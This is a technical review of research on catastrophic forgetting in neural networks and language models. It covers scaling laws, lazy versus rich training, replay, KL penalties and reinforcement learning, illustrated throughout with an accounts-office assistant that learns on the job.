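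Learning on the job is closer to the fixed-data case. The accounts office can buy more compute, but that won't bring in more invoices, and it closes its books for the year only once. The quantity of text is also close to Patel's estimate of what a person takes in before adulthood. The office needs to know how much an assistant can learn from limited experience if compute is cheap.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a single model could learn a good deal more from the same text than it does with standard training, without anyone having to run a group of models afterwards. They trained one 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by a group of eight models, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement. A new model trained on text from just one earlier model of the same size also beat that earlier model, and its loss roughly matched the estimated lower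 limit for ever larger single models.

Some of these gains may not carry over to a model that has already been trained. Weight decay did not help in the experiment with further training on mathematics. With 4 billion tokens of data, smaller batches and repetition raised the average score from 30.6% to 35.8%, and averaging eight models raised it further to 40.6%. About half the improvement therefore came from better settings rather than a new method.

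Weak settings can also make a new method look better than it is. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, revisited claims that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, beat ordinary models when data is scarce. With standard weight decay, the diffusion model did win, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, both improved and the advantage disappeared, at 3.48 against 3.42. (The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the ordinary model may not really be ahead.)

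Hiding words helped a little when Xu and colleagues added it to well-tuned ordinary training. The reduction in loss grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, and they estimate that the method is worth about 1.3 times as much data. They also found that a shortage of data raises the loss of large models more than that of small ones. The standard scaling law adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts the same increase at every size. Researchers who use the standard law to study learning from scarce experience could mistake the extra loss in large models for an effect of their method.

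### From pretraining to continual learning

Over about a decade, one new network design had a clearly steeper slope, and developers made one correction to how they split their compute budgets. Whether mixture-of-experts changed the slope is disputed. Most other changes reduced the compute needed by a small constant factor. A new learning method could therefore change the slope, but that shouldn't be the default assumption.

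The count may be too low, because researchers usually try ideas on small models first and may have dropped some whose advantage appears only at large scale. Forethought expects larger experiments to make such methods easier to notice. Conversely, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

It is unclear how far the record applies to continual learning, because every slope in it comes from training on a fixed collection of text and testing on similar text. None of the experiments tested whether a model could later learn something new and retain what it had already learned. The transformer's steeper slope therefore doesn't show whether a larger transformer forgets less, and a method that leaves the pretraining curve unchanged could still greatly improve retention.

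The scarce-data experiments are a better analogy for continual learning, though they too trained on all their data together. Weight decay and averaging several models were both old techniques that developers with plenty of fresh text had little reason to push far. Both lowered the floor on loss once text became the limit. Continual learning has different limits, since old data may be gone and new experience comes only once. A method's record in pretraining is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in continual learning, and the slopes for forgetting and for new learning have to be measured directly.

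## Theory and small-network experiments: when a wider network forgets less

Between 2021 and 2023, three research groups tested whether bigger image classifiers forget less, and got conflicting results. They used similar tests, in which a network learns to sort pictures into a few classes, then trains on other classes without seeing the first pictures again. The researchers then measure how much accuracy it has lost on the first classes.

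In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) took networks pretrained on about 14 million labelled images and trained them first on five classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and then on the other five. A vision transformer (a transformer adapted to images) with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first five classes, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Pretrained ResNets, an older type of image network, also forgot less as they grew. ResNets trained from scratch forgot far more, and making them bigger brought no clear improvement. The researchers had stopped the pretrained networks' training on the first task early so that both groups had equal accuracy on it, so the difference wasn't due to how well they had learned that task.

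On other pairs of image tasks, the pretrained networks' results improved roughly as a power of model size, with exponents from 0.31 to 1.53. But the experiments covered only three sizes of transformer and five of ResNet, too few to tell with any confidence whether the results would keep improving with size or level off.

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) found that wider networks, which have more units in each layer, forgot less even without pretraining. On five handwritten-digit tasks, each with the digits rotated to a different angle, widening the layers from 32 units to 2,048 cut average forgetting from 36.9 percentage points to 26.7. On 20 photograph tasks, an eightfold widening cut it from 37.3 points to 29.4. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so they did not forget less simply because they had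 learned less. Adding layers did not help. Of two networks with about 3.6 million parameters, one with 10 wide layers forgot 29.4 points and one with 28 narrow layers forgot 36.2.

Widening the network was an inefficient way to reduce forgetting. In the digit experiment, the widest network had about 220 times as many parameters as the narrowest but forgot only 28% less. At that rate, halving the forgetting would take about 100,000 times as many parameters. Replay was far more efficient. A 32-unit network that replayed 125 or 250 stored examples came close to much wider networks that replayed none. Mirzadeh and colleagues warn against using width to fight forgetting because it wastes computation.

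In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) questioned the theory that wider networks forget less because a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. Even a two-layer network with 10 million hidden units failed a test of near-linearity that an infinitely wide one would pass. Mirzadeh and colleagues had trained for only five passes through each task's data. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) report in *The Importance of Being Lazy* that Wenger's group found that longer training removes the benefit of width.

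### How learning one task damages another

Suppose a network has learned task 1 and now takes a training step on task 2. The gradient of task 2's error, ∇L₂, is the direction in weight space that raises that error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way, by −η∇L₂, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the error on task 1 changes by about

ΔL₁ ≈ −η·(∇L₁ · ∇L₂)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the step raises the error on task 1, and the network forgets. If they are perpendicular, the step does not change that error. If they point the same way, the error falls, which is called backward transfer.

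A network that has fully learned task 1 has almost no gradient left there, so the first step does little harm. The damage builds up over many steps, and it is easier to follow through the network's outputs, as Graldi and colleagues do. Let f(x₁) be the output for an old example and e(x₂) the remaining error on a new one. During training on task 2, and leaving out a constant factor,

df(x₁)/dt = Σ K(x₁, x₂)·e(x₂)

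where the sum runs over the new examples. K(x₁, x₂) is the overlap between two gradients, which show how each weight affects the output for x₁ and for x₂. When the overlap is large, correcting the new example also shifts the answer to the old one, and if the old answer was right, any shift makes it wrong. For example, teaching the accounts assistant that a new supplier bills in dollars could change its answer about the supplier that bills in euros, because both answers depend on many of the same weights.

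### Lazy and rich training

The hidden layers of a network turn its input into internal features, such as edges or shapes in an image, and the output layer combines these features into an answer. In lazy training, the features stay close to their initial values, and many tiny weight changes add up to the right output. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. This also changes the overlap K, and training on task 2 can overwrite features that the answers to task 1 rely on.

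To control how far the features move during training, Graldi and colleagues divide the network's output by a number γ and multiply the learning rate by γ², so that the output still changes at about the same speed. With a larger γ, the features have to move further to produce the same change in output. In a network with N units per layer, the distance the features move is roughly proportional to γ/√N.

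What widening does therefore depends on the rule for choosing γ, which is part of the network's parameterization:

- Under the neural tangent parameterization, γ stays at 1, so the features move less as the network widens. Going from 64 units to 4,096 reduces the movement to about an eighth. Graldi and colleagues treat this as equivalent to the default in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks.
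- Under the maximal update parameterization, γ = γ₀√N. The width cancels, and the movement depends on γ₀ alone. Training is lazy when γ₀ is close to 0 and rich when it is 1.

If forgetting comes from changes in a network's features, widening should reduce it under the neural tangent rule and make little difference under the maximal update rule, even though both networks gain the same number of units. Mirzadeh and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In their wider networks, the weights stayed closer to the values they had after task 1, and the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular.

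Mirzadeh and colleagues also constructed an example in which spare capacity cannot explain the difference in forgetting. They compared a linear model with a two-layer network without a nonlinear step, which can represent exactly the same functions. On one pair of tasks, the linear model forgets nothing, but the two-layer network can forget because its extra layer gives it features that training can change.

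### Testing the explanation

Graldi and colleagues trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks of two classes each. They measured forgetting as a share of the accuracy first reached, because a raw drop can make a network that learned poorly seem to forget less. For example, a network that falls from 40% to 30% loses fewer points than one that falls from 100% to 80%, but it loses a quarter of its initial accuracy rather than a fifth.

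Forgetting fell with width under the neural tangent rule but not under the maximal update rule with γ₀ = 1, where the curves for the wider networks almost coincided. The researchers also derived equations for an infinitely wide two-layer network and solved them for two tasks made from 30 handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently in each task. As finite networks widened, their forgetting approached the predicted limit for each rule. In rich training it approached from below, so widening these networks increased forgetting.

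Graldi and colleagues then varied γ₀. At low values the features hardly moved, the networks forgot little, and wider ones forgot even less. Above a certain value, feature movement and forgetting both rose sharply, and width no longer helped. The rise may be this sharp partly because of the learning-rate rule, which they suspect sets the rate too high for rich training.

A lazily trained network learns each task less well because it can't adapt its features. When the researchers trained on all ten classes together, more feature learning always lowered the error. When the tasks came in sequence, the final error was lowest at γ₀ ≈ 0.1, both on split CIFAR-10 and on the shuffled digits. That optimum stayed the same across widths, so a developer could find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. At higher values of γ₀, additional width did not improve the final result, and the tradeoff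 between learning and retention remained even at infinite width.

The same mechanism explains why longer training cancelled the benefit of width. When Graldi and colleagues repeated that experiment under the neural tangent rule, longer training moved the features further, increased forgetting and shrank the advantage of wide networks. Depth has a similar effect, because adding layers makes the features move more under either rule. With a corrected rule that keeps this movement constant, forgetting did not change with depth. This partly reconciles the conflicting results on networks trained from scratch, because Ramasesh and colleagues enlarged their ResNets mainly by adding layers, from 26 to 200.

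#### Similar tasks and pretraining

The best γ₀ depends on how alike the tasks are. In the digit experiments, Graldi and colleagues varied the share of pixels that kept their place from one task to the next. With more similar tasks, the features changed less at any given γ₀, the sharp rise in forgetting came at a higher γ₀, and the best γ₀ moved towards 1.

The same pattern appeared on TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs. With five tasks of two classes each, width did not reduce forgetting, and an intermediate γ₀ was best. With 40 classes in each task, γ₀ = 1 was best, and wider networks had both less forgetting and lower error. In that case training was rich at first and lazy afterwards, apparently because the features learned from the first 40 classes were broad enough for the later tasks and needed little further change.

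This is likely why size helped Ramasesh and colleagues' pretrained networks. It also qualifies Graldi and colleagues' claim that width helps only when it reduces feature learning. In the 40-class experiment, width helped even though the rule was meant to keep feature learning the same at every width. Forgetting seems to depend on how much the features change during later tasks, and a network can keep that change small either by learning lazily throughout or by learning good features first.

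### Proofs for simpler models

Several proofs support the idea that larger models forget less, but mostly for models whose features stay fixed during training. Graldi and colleagues cite two works as proving this for linear regression, one of which is Goldfarb and Hand's *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2023). The intuition is that unrelated examples overlap less when a model has more features. Two random directions in p dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√p, so a model with 100 times as many features has about a tenth of the overlap. Because a linear model's features are fixed, these proofs describe something like the lazy case and don't cover models whose features change during training.

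Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, prove a result for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial tasks that no straight line can solve. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their upper limit on the forgetting of the training data has the form

forgetting ≤ R + c·(ηT)²·K²/√m

where m is the number of hidden units, K the number of tasks, T the number of training steps per task, and c a constant. The second term falls slowly with width and rises quickly with training time. If each task trains for twice as long, the network needs 16 times as many units to keep that term the same, and the same is true if the number of tasks doubles. This agrees with the finding that longer training uses up the benefit of width.

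R does not depend on width. Part of it shrinks when the later tasks have more training data, so width and data have to grow together to make the guarantee strong. The formula is an upper limit and the real forgetting may be lower, so it doesn't prove that a floor exists. Taheri and colleagues also describe an earlier, more general analysis by Guha and Lakshman, in which added width always reduces forgetting, but by less and less.

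Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*. They argue that a network's ability to represent new tasks declines whenever those tasks keep differing from earlier ones, whatever the network's design or training method. They define "effective capacity" as a loss, so a higher value is worse, and prove that it diverges as the number of tasks increases. Their experiments range from a small network fitting sine waves to a language model with 134 million parameters.

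The proof is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that every new task changes the data by at least some minimum amount and that the loss always responds by at least some minimum amount. With enough tasks, the sum of these increments grows without limit. The definition of capacity also sums the worst loss at every stage from the current task to the last. A network whose worst loss stayed at 0.1 forever would score 1 over ten tasks and 10 over a hundred, so its "capacity" would diverge even though it never got worse.

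The theorem also does not compare networks of different sizes, since it holds the architecture fixed. Suppose each new task added 0.01 to a small network's loss and 0.001 to a large one's. Both losses would grow without limit, but the large network could learn ten times as many tasks before its loss rose by the same amount, which might be enough in practice. Chakraborty and Raghavan give a good reason to doubt that a fixed network can learn an endless series of different tasks, but they do not rule out that size helps over a useful period.

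### How far this carries to language models

Language models resemble the pretrained image networks much more than those trained from scratch. Pretraining on varied text gives them broad features, so they may be able to learn a new task without changing those features much. Mehta and colleagues' *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) also found that pretrained networks forget significantly less than networks without pretraining that start from about the same accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Mehta's group attributed this to flatness, meaning that the weights sit in a region where moving them raises the error only slowly. This is compatible with lazy training, because forgetting depends on both how far the weights move and how much each movement raises the error.

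But these tests mostly measure whether a network retains one small task after learning another, and an assistant also has to keep the abilities it gained in pretraining. *Transfer without Forgetting* (2022) tracked a pretrained ResNet as it learned a series of photograph tasks. Most of its layers changed little, and the last block changed most, yet it quickly lost its performance on the pretraining task. A language model could likewise retain in June what it learned from January's invoices while getting worse at writing or arithmetic, and a test on invoices alone would not detect the decline.

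The split CIFAR-10 experiments also made retention easier by giving each task its own output layer, so the network never had to work out which task a picture belonged to. A language model uses the same output layer for every task. Ramasesh and colleagues found that size and pretraining largely prevented forgetting in a test with a single output layer, but the two tasks in that test used the same broad categories, with different animals or objects as examples of each.

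Developers also usually give larger language models more data, while most of the image studies held the data fixed. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, show why this could matter, although they measure how well networks learn later material, not how much they forget. They first trained small image networks on pictures with random labels, then mostly on correct ones. Starting with random labels left narrow networks permanently less accurate but barely affected wide ones. When they increased data along with size, in language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the harm persisted at every size. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a higher error on English than models that started with English. The models that started with English also saw more of it in total, so the order of the data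 may not explain the whole gap.

The value γ₀ ≈ 0.1 probably won't carry over to language models, since it was already 1 for networks with a broad first task. The mechanism is a better guide. If it holds for language models, size should protect old knowledge best when the new work can use features the model already has. Processing a new supplier's invoices is probably work of this kind, but an unfamiliar accounting system might require new features, and learning them could damage old skills even in a very large model.

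## Language-model experiments: how forgetting changes with size, data and training method

Researchers can measure a language model's old and new abilities in the same unit, the error in predicting the next token. They can then fit a formula to forgetting, as they do for pretraining. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, in which a finished model trains further on a smaller body of new material.

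### Laws fitted to forgetting and further training

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fitted an early law of this kind to a single model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat. The new material was either instruction-following examples or 100 news articles more recent than the model. The training method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The runs varied the number of added weights, P, and the number of training steps, T, and gave two formulas:

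L_f = s − c·L_new

L_new = k·[(a/P)^α + (b/T)^β]^ρ + m

L_new is the error on the new material, and L_f is the forgetting, measured by how badly the tuned model predicts the original model's outputs on Wikipedia text. The other letters are fitted constants. The constant c was 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news, so each 0.1 drop in L_new raised L_f by about 0.17 and 0.11 respectively. Adding more weights or training for more steps lowers L_new towards m and raises L_f towards a ceiling. If this law holds, stopping early or training fewer weights reduces forgetting only by reducing what the model learns.

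The law does not directly predict how much larger models forget, because P is not the size of the model. Kalajdzievski cites another study in which larger models forgot more, and infers that this was mainly because they learned the new material better. The measure also counts every change as forgetting, even a corrected mistake. After instruction training, the model's score on hard multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model just 67.2% of the time. Some changes were clearly harmful. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, while the instruction-trained model refused 16.

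Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, varied the size of the whole model. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from one of 12 kinds of text. In some runs, up to 5% of the training mix was replay, meaning text from the original pretraining collection. They fitted the error on pretraining text after fine-tuning as

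L_pt = L₀ + A·D^β / [(1 + B·p)·N]^α + E

L₀ is the error before fine-tuning, D the number of new tokens available, N the model's size and p the replayed share. The other constants depend on the kind of text. Forgetting rises with the amount of new text and falls with model size, but not below E, which is only 0.05 or 0.06. Bethune and colleagues attribute this floor to fine-tuning at a higher learning rate than the one pretraining ended on, which undoes some of the benefit of pretraining's final low-rate steps even if the text stays the same.

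The table applies their fitted constants to 30 million new tokens and gives the forgetting above E.

| New text | 41M parameters, no replay | 1.27B, no replay | 41M, 1% replay | 1.27B, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.76 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Scientific papers | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Increasing model size reduces forgetting much faster than it reduces pretraining error. The exponent α ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, so halving forgetting requires a model 2.4 to 9 times as large. Forgetting falls even if the new text grows in proportion to the model, because α is larger than β for all 12 kinds of text.

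Replay enters the formula as a multiplier on model size. A model trained with 1% replay forgets as little as a model 3.6 to 92 times larger trained without replay. For scientific papers, the multiplier is 6.4. Pretraining used about 100 tokens per parameter at every size, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size, and a multiplier of 6.4 amounts to a compute-equivalent gain of about 41. The gain is the same at every scale, but this follows from the formula Bethune and colleagues chose, in which replay cannot change the exponent α.

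They tested the law by fitting it to models of up to 334 million parameters and using it to predict the loss of the two larger models. The average error was 0.83% of the total loss. For a loss of 3, that is 0.025, half the forgetting listed in the table for the largest model on scientific papers. The test therefore supports the law's predictions of total loss more firmly than its predictions of forgetting.

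#### Continued pretraining in a new language

Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Language Barriers*, studied a much larger dose of new material. They took English models of 40 sizes, from about 40 million to 5 billion parameters, and trained each on 20 Chinese tokens per parameter. They also trained Chinese models of the same sizes from scratch. Their law predicts the error on Chinese, so it measures transfer and not forgetting:

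L(N, D) = 1.55 + 420/N^0.40 + 433/(D^0.20·N^0.08)

For training from scratch, the last term is 720/D^0.30. The factor N^0.08 means that a larger model gets more out of the same amount of Chinese text, presumably because it transfers more from English, but the larger models had also been trained on more English. The published constants are rounded too coarsely to compare the two versions directly. For a 100-million-parameter model, they give a loss of about 3.2 with the English start and 3.0 without it, the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues measured.

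Their fits of loss against compute are a better guide. The lowest loss at each compute budget C was 33.7·C^(−0.0579) when training from scratch and 32.0·C^(−0.0575) when starting from an English model. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 1.9 at 10^18 FLOPs and 1.8 at 10^22. Starting from an English model reduces the compute needed to learn Chinese by a nearly constant factor of a little under two and hardly changes the slope. This saving excludes the compute used to train the English model.

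Training on Chinese alone caused severe forgetting of English. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the error on English rose from 2.40 to 3.68, and smaller models did worse. When Zheng and colleagues mixed English back in, the English error rose at first and later fell below its starting value. This replay used part of the compute, but the error on Chinese depended only on the compute used for Chinese text, whether English made up 1% of the mix or 80%.

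### Spare capacity and self-generated replay

In both of these studies, larger models also trained on more pretraining text, so neither could separate the effect of model size from that of data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained two versions of a tiny model with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000. Then they taught both versions Spanish, with a penalty for changing what the model had learned before.

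The lightly trained version improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The heavily trained version could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English, and a stronger penalty reduced the English loss only by limiting the Spanish gain. Training order was not the whole problem, because no mixture gave a low error in both languages even when Marek and colleagues pretrained the small model on English and Spanish together until it converged.

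Marek and colleagues explain this by capacity. They cite earlier work that puts the capacity of a transformer at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for this model. A model that has filled its capacity must overwrite something to store anything new. They inferred how much information their models held from model size and pretraining loss, rather than measuring it.

They also pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned each one to the same standard in Spanish. The larger models forgot less, but they had also trained on fewer tokens, because a larger model needs fewer to reach a given loss. The runs at a fixed size show that extra tokens alone increase forgetting, so larger size and fewer tokens plausibly both reduce forgetting by leaving the model spare capacity.

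#### How the model supplies its own old data

The penalty that Marek and colleagues used adds a second term to the training objective:

L_total = L_new + λ·L_replay

Here λ sets how strongly the training protects old abilities. The replay term can be the ordinary next-token error on old text. In most of the experiments, though, it was the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives each possible next token y the probability π₀(y) and the tuned model gives it π(y), then

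KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y)·log[π₀(y)/π(y)]

The sum is zero when the two models agree and grows as the tuned model gives less probability to tokens that were likely under the original model. Penalising this sum on old text still allows the tuned model's predictions to change on other text.

This normally requires old text, which an assistant's owner may not have. A language model can produce a substitute because it learned to generate text like its training data. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model and had it generate text from only a start-of-document marker, without storing examples or writing prompts.

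In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, it lost its accuracy on each task as it learned the later ones, but it lost no accuracy when it also trained on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself.

In a more realistic test, a 205-million-parameter model was pretrained on 30 billion tokens of general text and then taught mathematics from 10 million tokens. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot general text. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot more, so training fewer weights did not reduce forgetting. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, and self-generated text worked as well as real pretraining text.

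They also tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model already trained to follow instructions, and taught it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They did not have the model's pretraining data, but it generated text resembling web pages and code when given only the start marker. A KL penalty on that text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The pretraining text of another model, OLMo 3, worked equally well with the KL penalty. Replaying the OLMo 3 text with the ordinary next-token error caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model was learning a second unfamiliar body of text.

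#### Forgetting as lost compute

Marek and colleagues measured forgetting as lost pretraining compute so they could compare the effects of model size and replay. If fine-tuning raises a model's pretraining loss to what it would have been with 10% fewer tokens, the model is counted as keeping 90% of its compute. Without replay, larger models kept more of their compute than smaller ones at the same pretraining loss. A KL penalty on old text removed most of the forgetting at every size they tried and had a much larger effect than model size.

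A small rise in loss can cancel the gains from a lot of compute, because lowering loss even slightly can take a lot of compute. Bethune and colleagues found that their smallest models could lose up to 80% of the progress made in pretraining. Their larger models lost a smaller share, but that share represented more GPU time because those models had taken so much more compute to train.

### Why more compute can increase forgetting

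Of the two versions of the 6-million-parameter model, the one trained with about 850 times as much compute forgot more. A developer can spend a larger budget on more parameters, which add capacity, or on more tokens for a model of fixed size, which use that capacity up.

Training the heavily trained version took about 3.6×10^18 FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could train a model with about 170 million parameters, which would have 29 times the capacity and much less text to retain. The curve of forgetting against compute therefore depends on how compute is split between model size and training text, and for some splits forgetting can increase with compute.

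Small models are cheaper to run, so developers train some of them on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. Marek and colleagues cite ratios of up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. A developer that chose such a model for the accounts assistant to keep running costs down would get the kind with the least spare capacity for the office's facts.

Those facts take up little of a model's capacity. If the assistant has to store 10,000 of them in six months, at 100 bits each, they would fill 250,000 to 500,000 parameters at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That is at most 0.05% of a billion-parameter model. A large model is therefore unlikely to run out of capacity on one office's invoices unless pretraining has already filled it almost completely. If it still forgets, the more likely cause is that nothing in the training protects the old knowledge.

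Extra compute can also be used to fine-tune more slowly. In the experiments on small models, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but took proportionally more steps to reach the same performance in Spanish, and below a certain rate, lowering it further stopped helping. Marek and colleagues found that replay prevented the forgetting that a high learning rate would otherwise cause, so they could keep the rate high and finish much sooner. Replay therefore made the extra compute unnecessary, at least for one new task.

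### How much replay a large model needs

Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% replay as a rule of thumb, while Zheng and colleagues recommend 5% to 30%. The gap is probably due to the amount of new material, since at most 30 million tokens of specialist text disturbs a model much less than billions of tokens in another language. The smaller experiments also replayed very little old text, only about 600,000 tokens in a typical run by its best point.

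Increasing model size does not eliminate forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model further on legal text with 10% replay. Its error on general text still rose by 0.125, and its scores on general tasks fell by 6.7 points.

They then used the model's own losses to choose what to replay. Their method scores each old example by how far its loss has risen since the start, and each new example by how far its loss is above that of a specialist model trained only on the new material. At every step, the highest-scoring half of the candidates becomes the training batch. The first batches are nearly all new text because nothing has been forgotten yet, and old examples enter as the model begins to forget them.

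The method cut the rise in general error from 0.125 to 0.071 and the fall in task scores from 6.7 points to 4.9, with the same performance on legal text. When the model learned German instead, the replayed share settled at about 24%, and the method protected the most fragile kinds of knowledge better than a fixed mixture did. It required extra computation, because Thede and colleagues had to train the specialist model first and score twice as many examples as they used. Their results suggest that a 1% replay share is too low for long training on new material, even in a model about ten times as large as any used to fit the law.

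### Training on the model's own attempts

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the choice of training method can reduce forgetting without replaying old data. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with on-policy reinforcement learning, which makes the model's own successful attempts more likely. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those that best combined new skills with old ones.

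Reinforcement learning raised the score on a new task while barely changing scores on six unrelated tests of general ability. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but reduced general ability, most sharply in mathematics. The two methods differed in the same way in a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters.

#### Why the nearest solution forgets least

There can be many equally correct ways to answer. Suppose the accounts assistant writes the right amount as "€1,200" 60% of the time and as "EUR 1200" 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the remaining 20%. Rewarding only correctness removes the wrong answers and keeps the two formats in proportion, at 75% and 25%. Fine-tuning the assistant on examples that all use "EUR 1200" moves it towards using that format every time. Both resulting models would always be correct, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.22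 for the first and 1.61 for the second.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the reward depends only on correctness, reinforcement learning of this kind converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof assumes that the set of possible models has a simple shape, which is not generally true of neural networks, so it explains the tendency but does not guarantee it for them.

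Of the predictors tested in an image network small enough to run about 500 fine-tunings per method to completion, the best was the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58% and changes in the internal features about half. This complicates the account from image networks in which forgetting follows from changes in features, since features can apparently change a good deal without altering the answers. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

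Two further results support the idea that distance from the original model matters more than the training algorithm. In the small network, supervised training on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On the science questions, a reinforcement-learning method that learned only from successful attempts did about as well as one that also learned from failures, so the benefit comes from training on the model's own outputs.

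That benefit is limited for learning on the job, because a reward can only reinforce a good answer if the model produces one at least occasionally. The model could learn to check its totals this way, but not a new supplier's bank details, which it would never guess. The method also needs many attempts (64 per question in these experiments) and a way to grade them.

### Do larger models forget less?

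Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised training on science questions with Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models began with better general ability, but the trade-off between that ability and accuracy on the new task looked the same at every size. None of the three reached high accuracy on the new task without losing a substantial amount of general ability.

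This seems to conflict with the fitted law. The largest model was 4.7 times the size of the smallest, and the exponents of Bethune and colleagues would predict 39% to 71% less forgetting in the largest. A difference that large should be visible even in noisy test scores. However, the exponents come from models no larger than 1.27 billion parameters, and the law may not hold for larger ones.

The studies also held different things fixed. Bethune and colleagues stopped training each model where it did best on the new text, and measured the loss on text like its pretraining data. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models at the same accuracy on a new task, and measured test scores. A test score can fall because the model has picked up a different answer format, even if its average loss on web text barely changes. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried only one task, and they did not control how the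 Qwen models were pretrained, so they could not match them by pretraining loss or spare capacity as Marek and colleagues did.

Both results could be right if forgetting has two causes. A small or heavily trained model forgets because it lacks spare capacity, which more parameters provide. A model with plenty of capacity can still forget if its new examples train it to answer differently from how it normally would. The answers in the science experiment came from another company's model, GPT-4o, and imitating them would change how a model of any size answers. Size would then help until capacity stopped being the limit, and reducing forgetting further would require replay or on-policy training.

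This evidence seems to weaken the claim that learning unavoidably causes forgetting. Kalajdzievski's linear relationship between the two describes fine-tuning with nothing to protect old knowledge, and Marek and colleagues broke the link by adding a KL penalty on old text. Replay may also break the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found, because it allows large changes on the new task while holding the old predictions steady. None of the methods they compared used replay.

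It is still unknown whether a better method changes the slope. Shenfeld and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on language models at only one size, so its advantage could grow, shrink or stay constant with scale. The replay results cover more sizes and are consistent with a large constant saving in Bethune and colleagues' law. Neither kind of experiment yet covers the long series of tasks that an assistant would meet in six months, and Marek and colleagues mostly taught their models one new thing.

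### Forgetting that is only lost access

A model can retain knowledge even when its score falls. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on invented biographies until it could recall every fact, then fine-tuned it only on biographies of new people. With one choice of new biographies, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined for good. The model never saw the old facts again, so the knowledge it recovered must have survived the collapse.

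They reproduced this in a much simpler network that links each subject to an answer. The internal signals for different subjects have a part in common, of strength α. When all the new answers lie in one region of the vocabulary, the early corrections agree on a direction, and each old fact's internal state h moves by

dh/dt = −α·δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Every old fact moves the same way, so the differences between them survive, but the model now favours the new kind of answer for everyone.

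Suppose the accounts assistant learns about fifty new suppliers that all bill in dollars. It may start to answer "dollars" for the old supplier that bills in euros, although it still stores the information that distinguishes that supplier. As it learns the new suppliers one by one, the general bias towards dollars stops helping. A normalisation step, which keeps the total strength of each signal fixed, then makes the bias harmful to the new facts as well, so training reverses it. In the simple network, the old facts never came back without that step.

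The slow decline, by contrast, comes from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate rather than cancel. Palit and colleagues consider only this decline catastrophic. In a pretrained language model, accuracy on old facts recovered without intervention only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers. But removing a single direction from each weight update also restored old facts, without lowering accuracy on the new ones.

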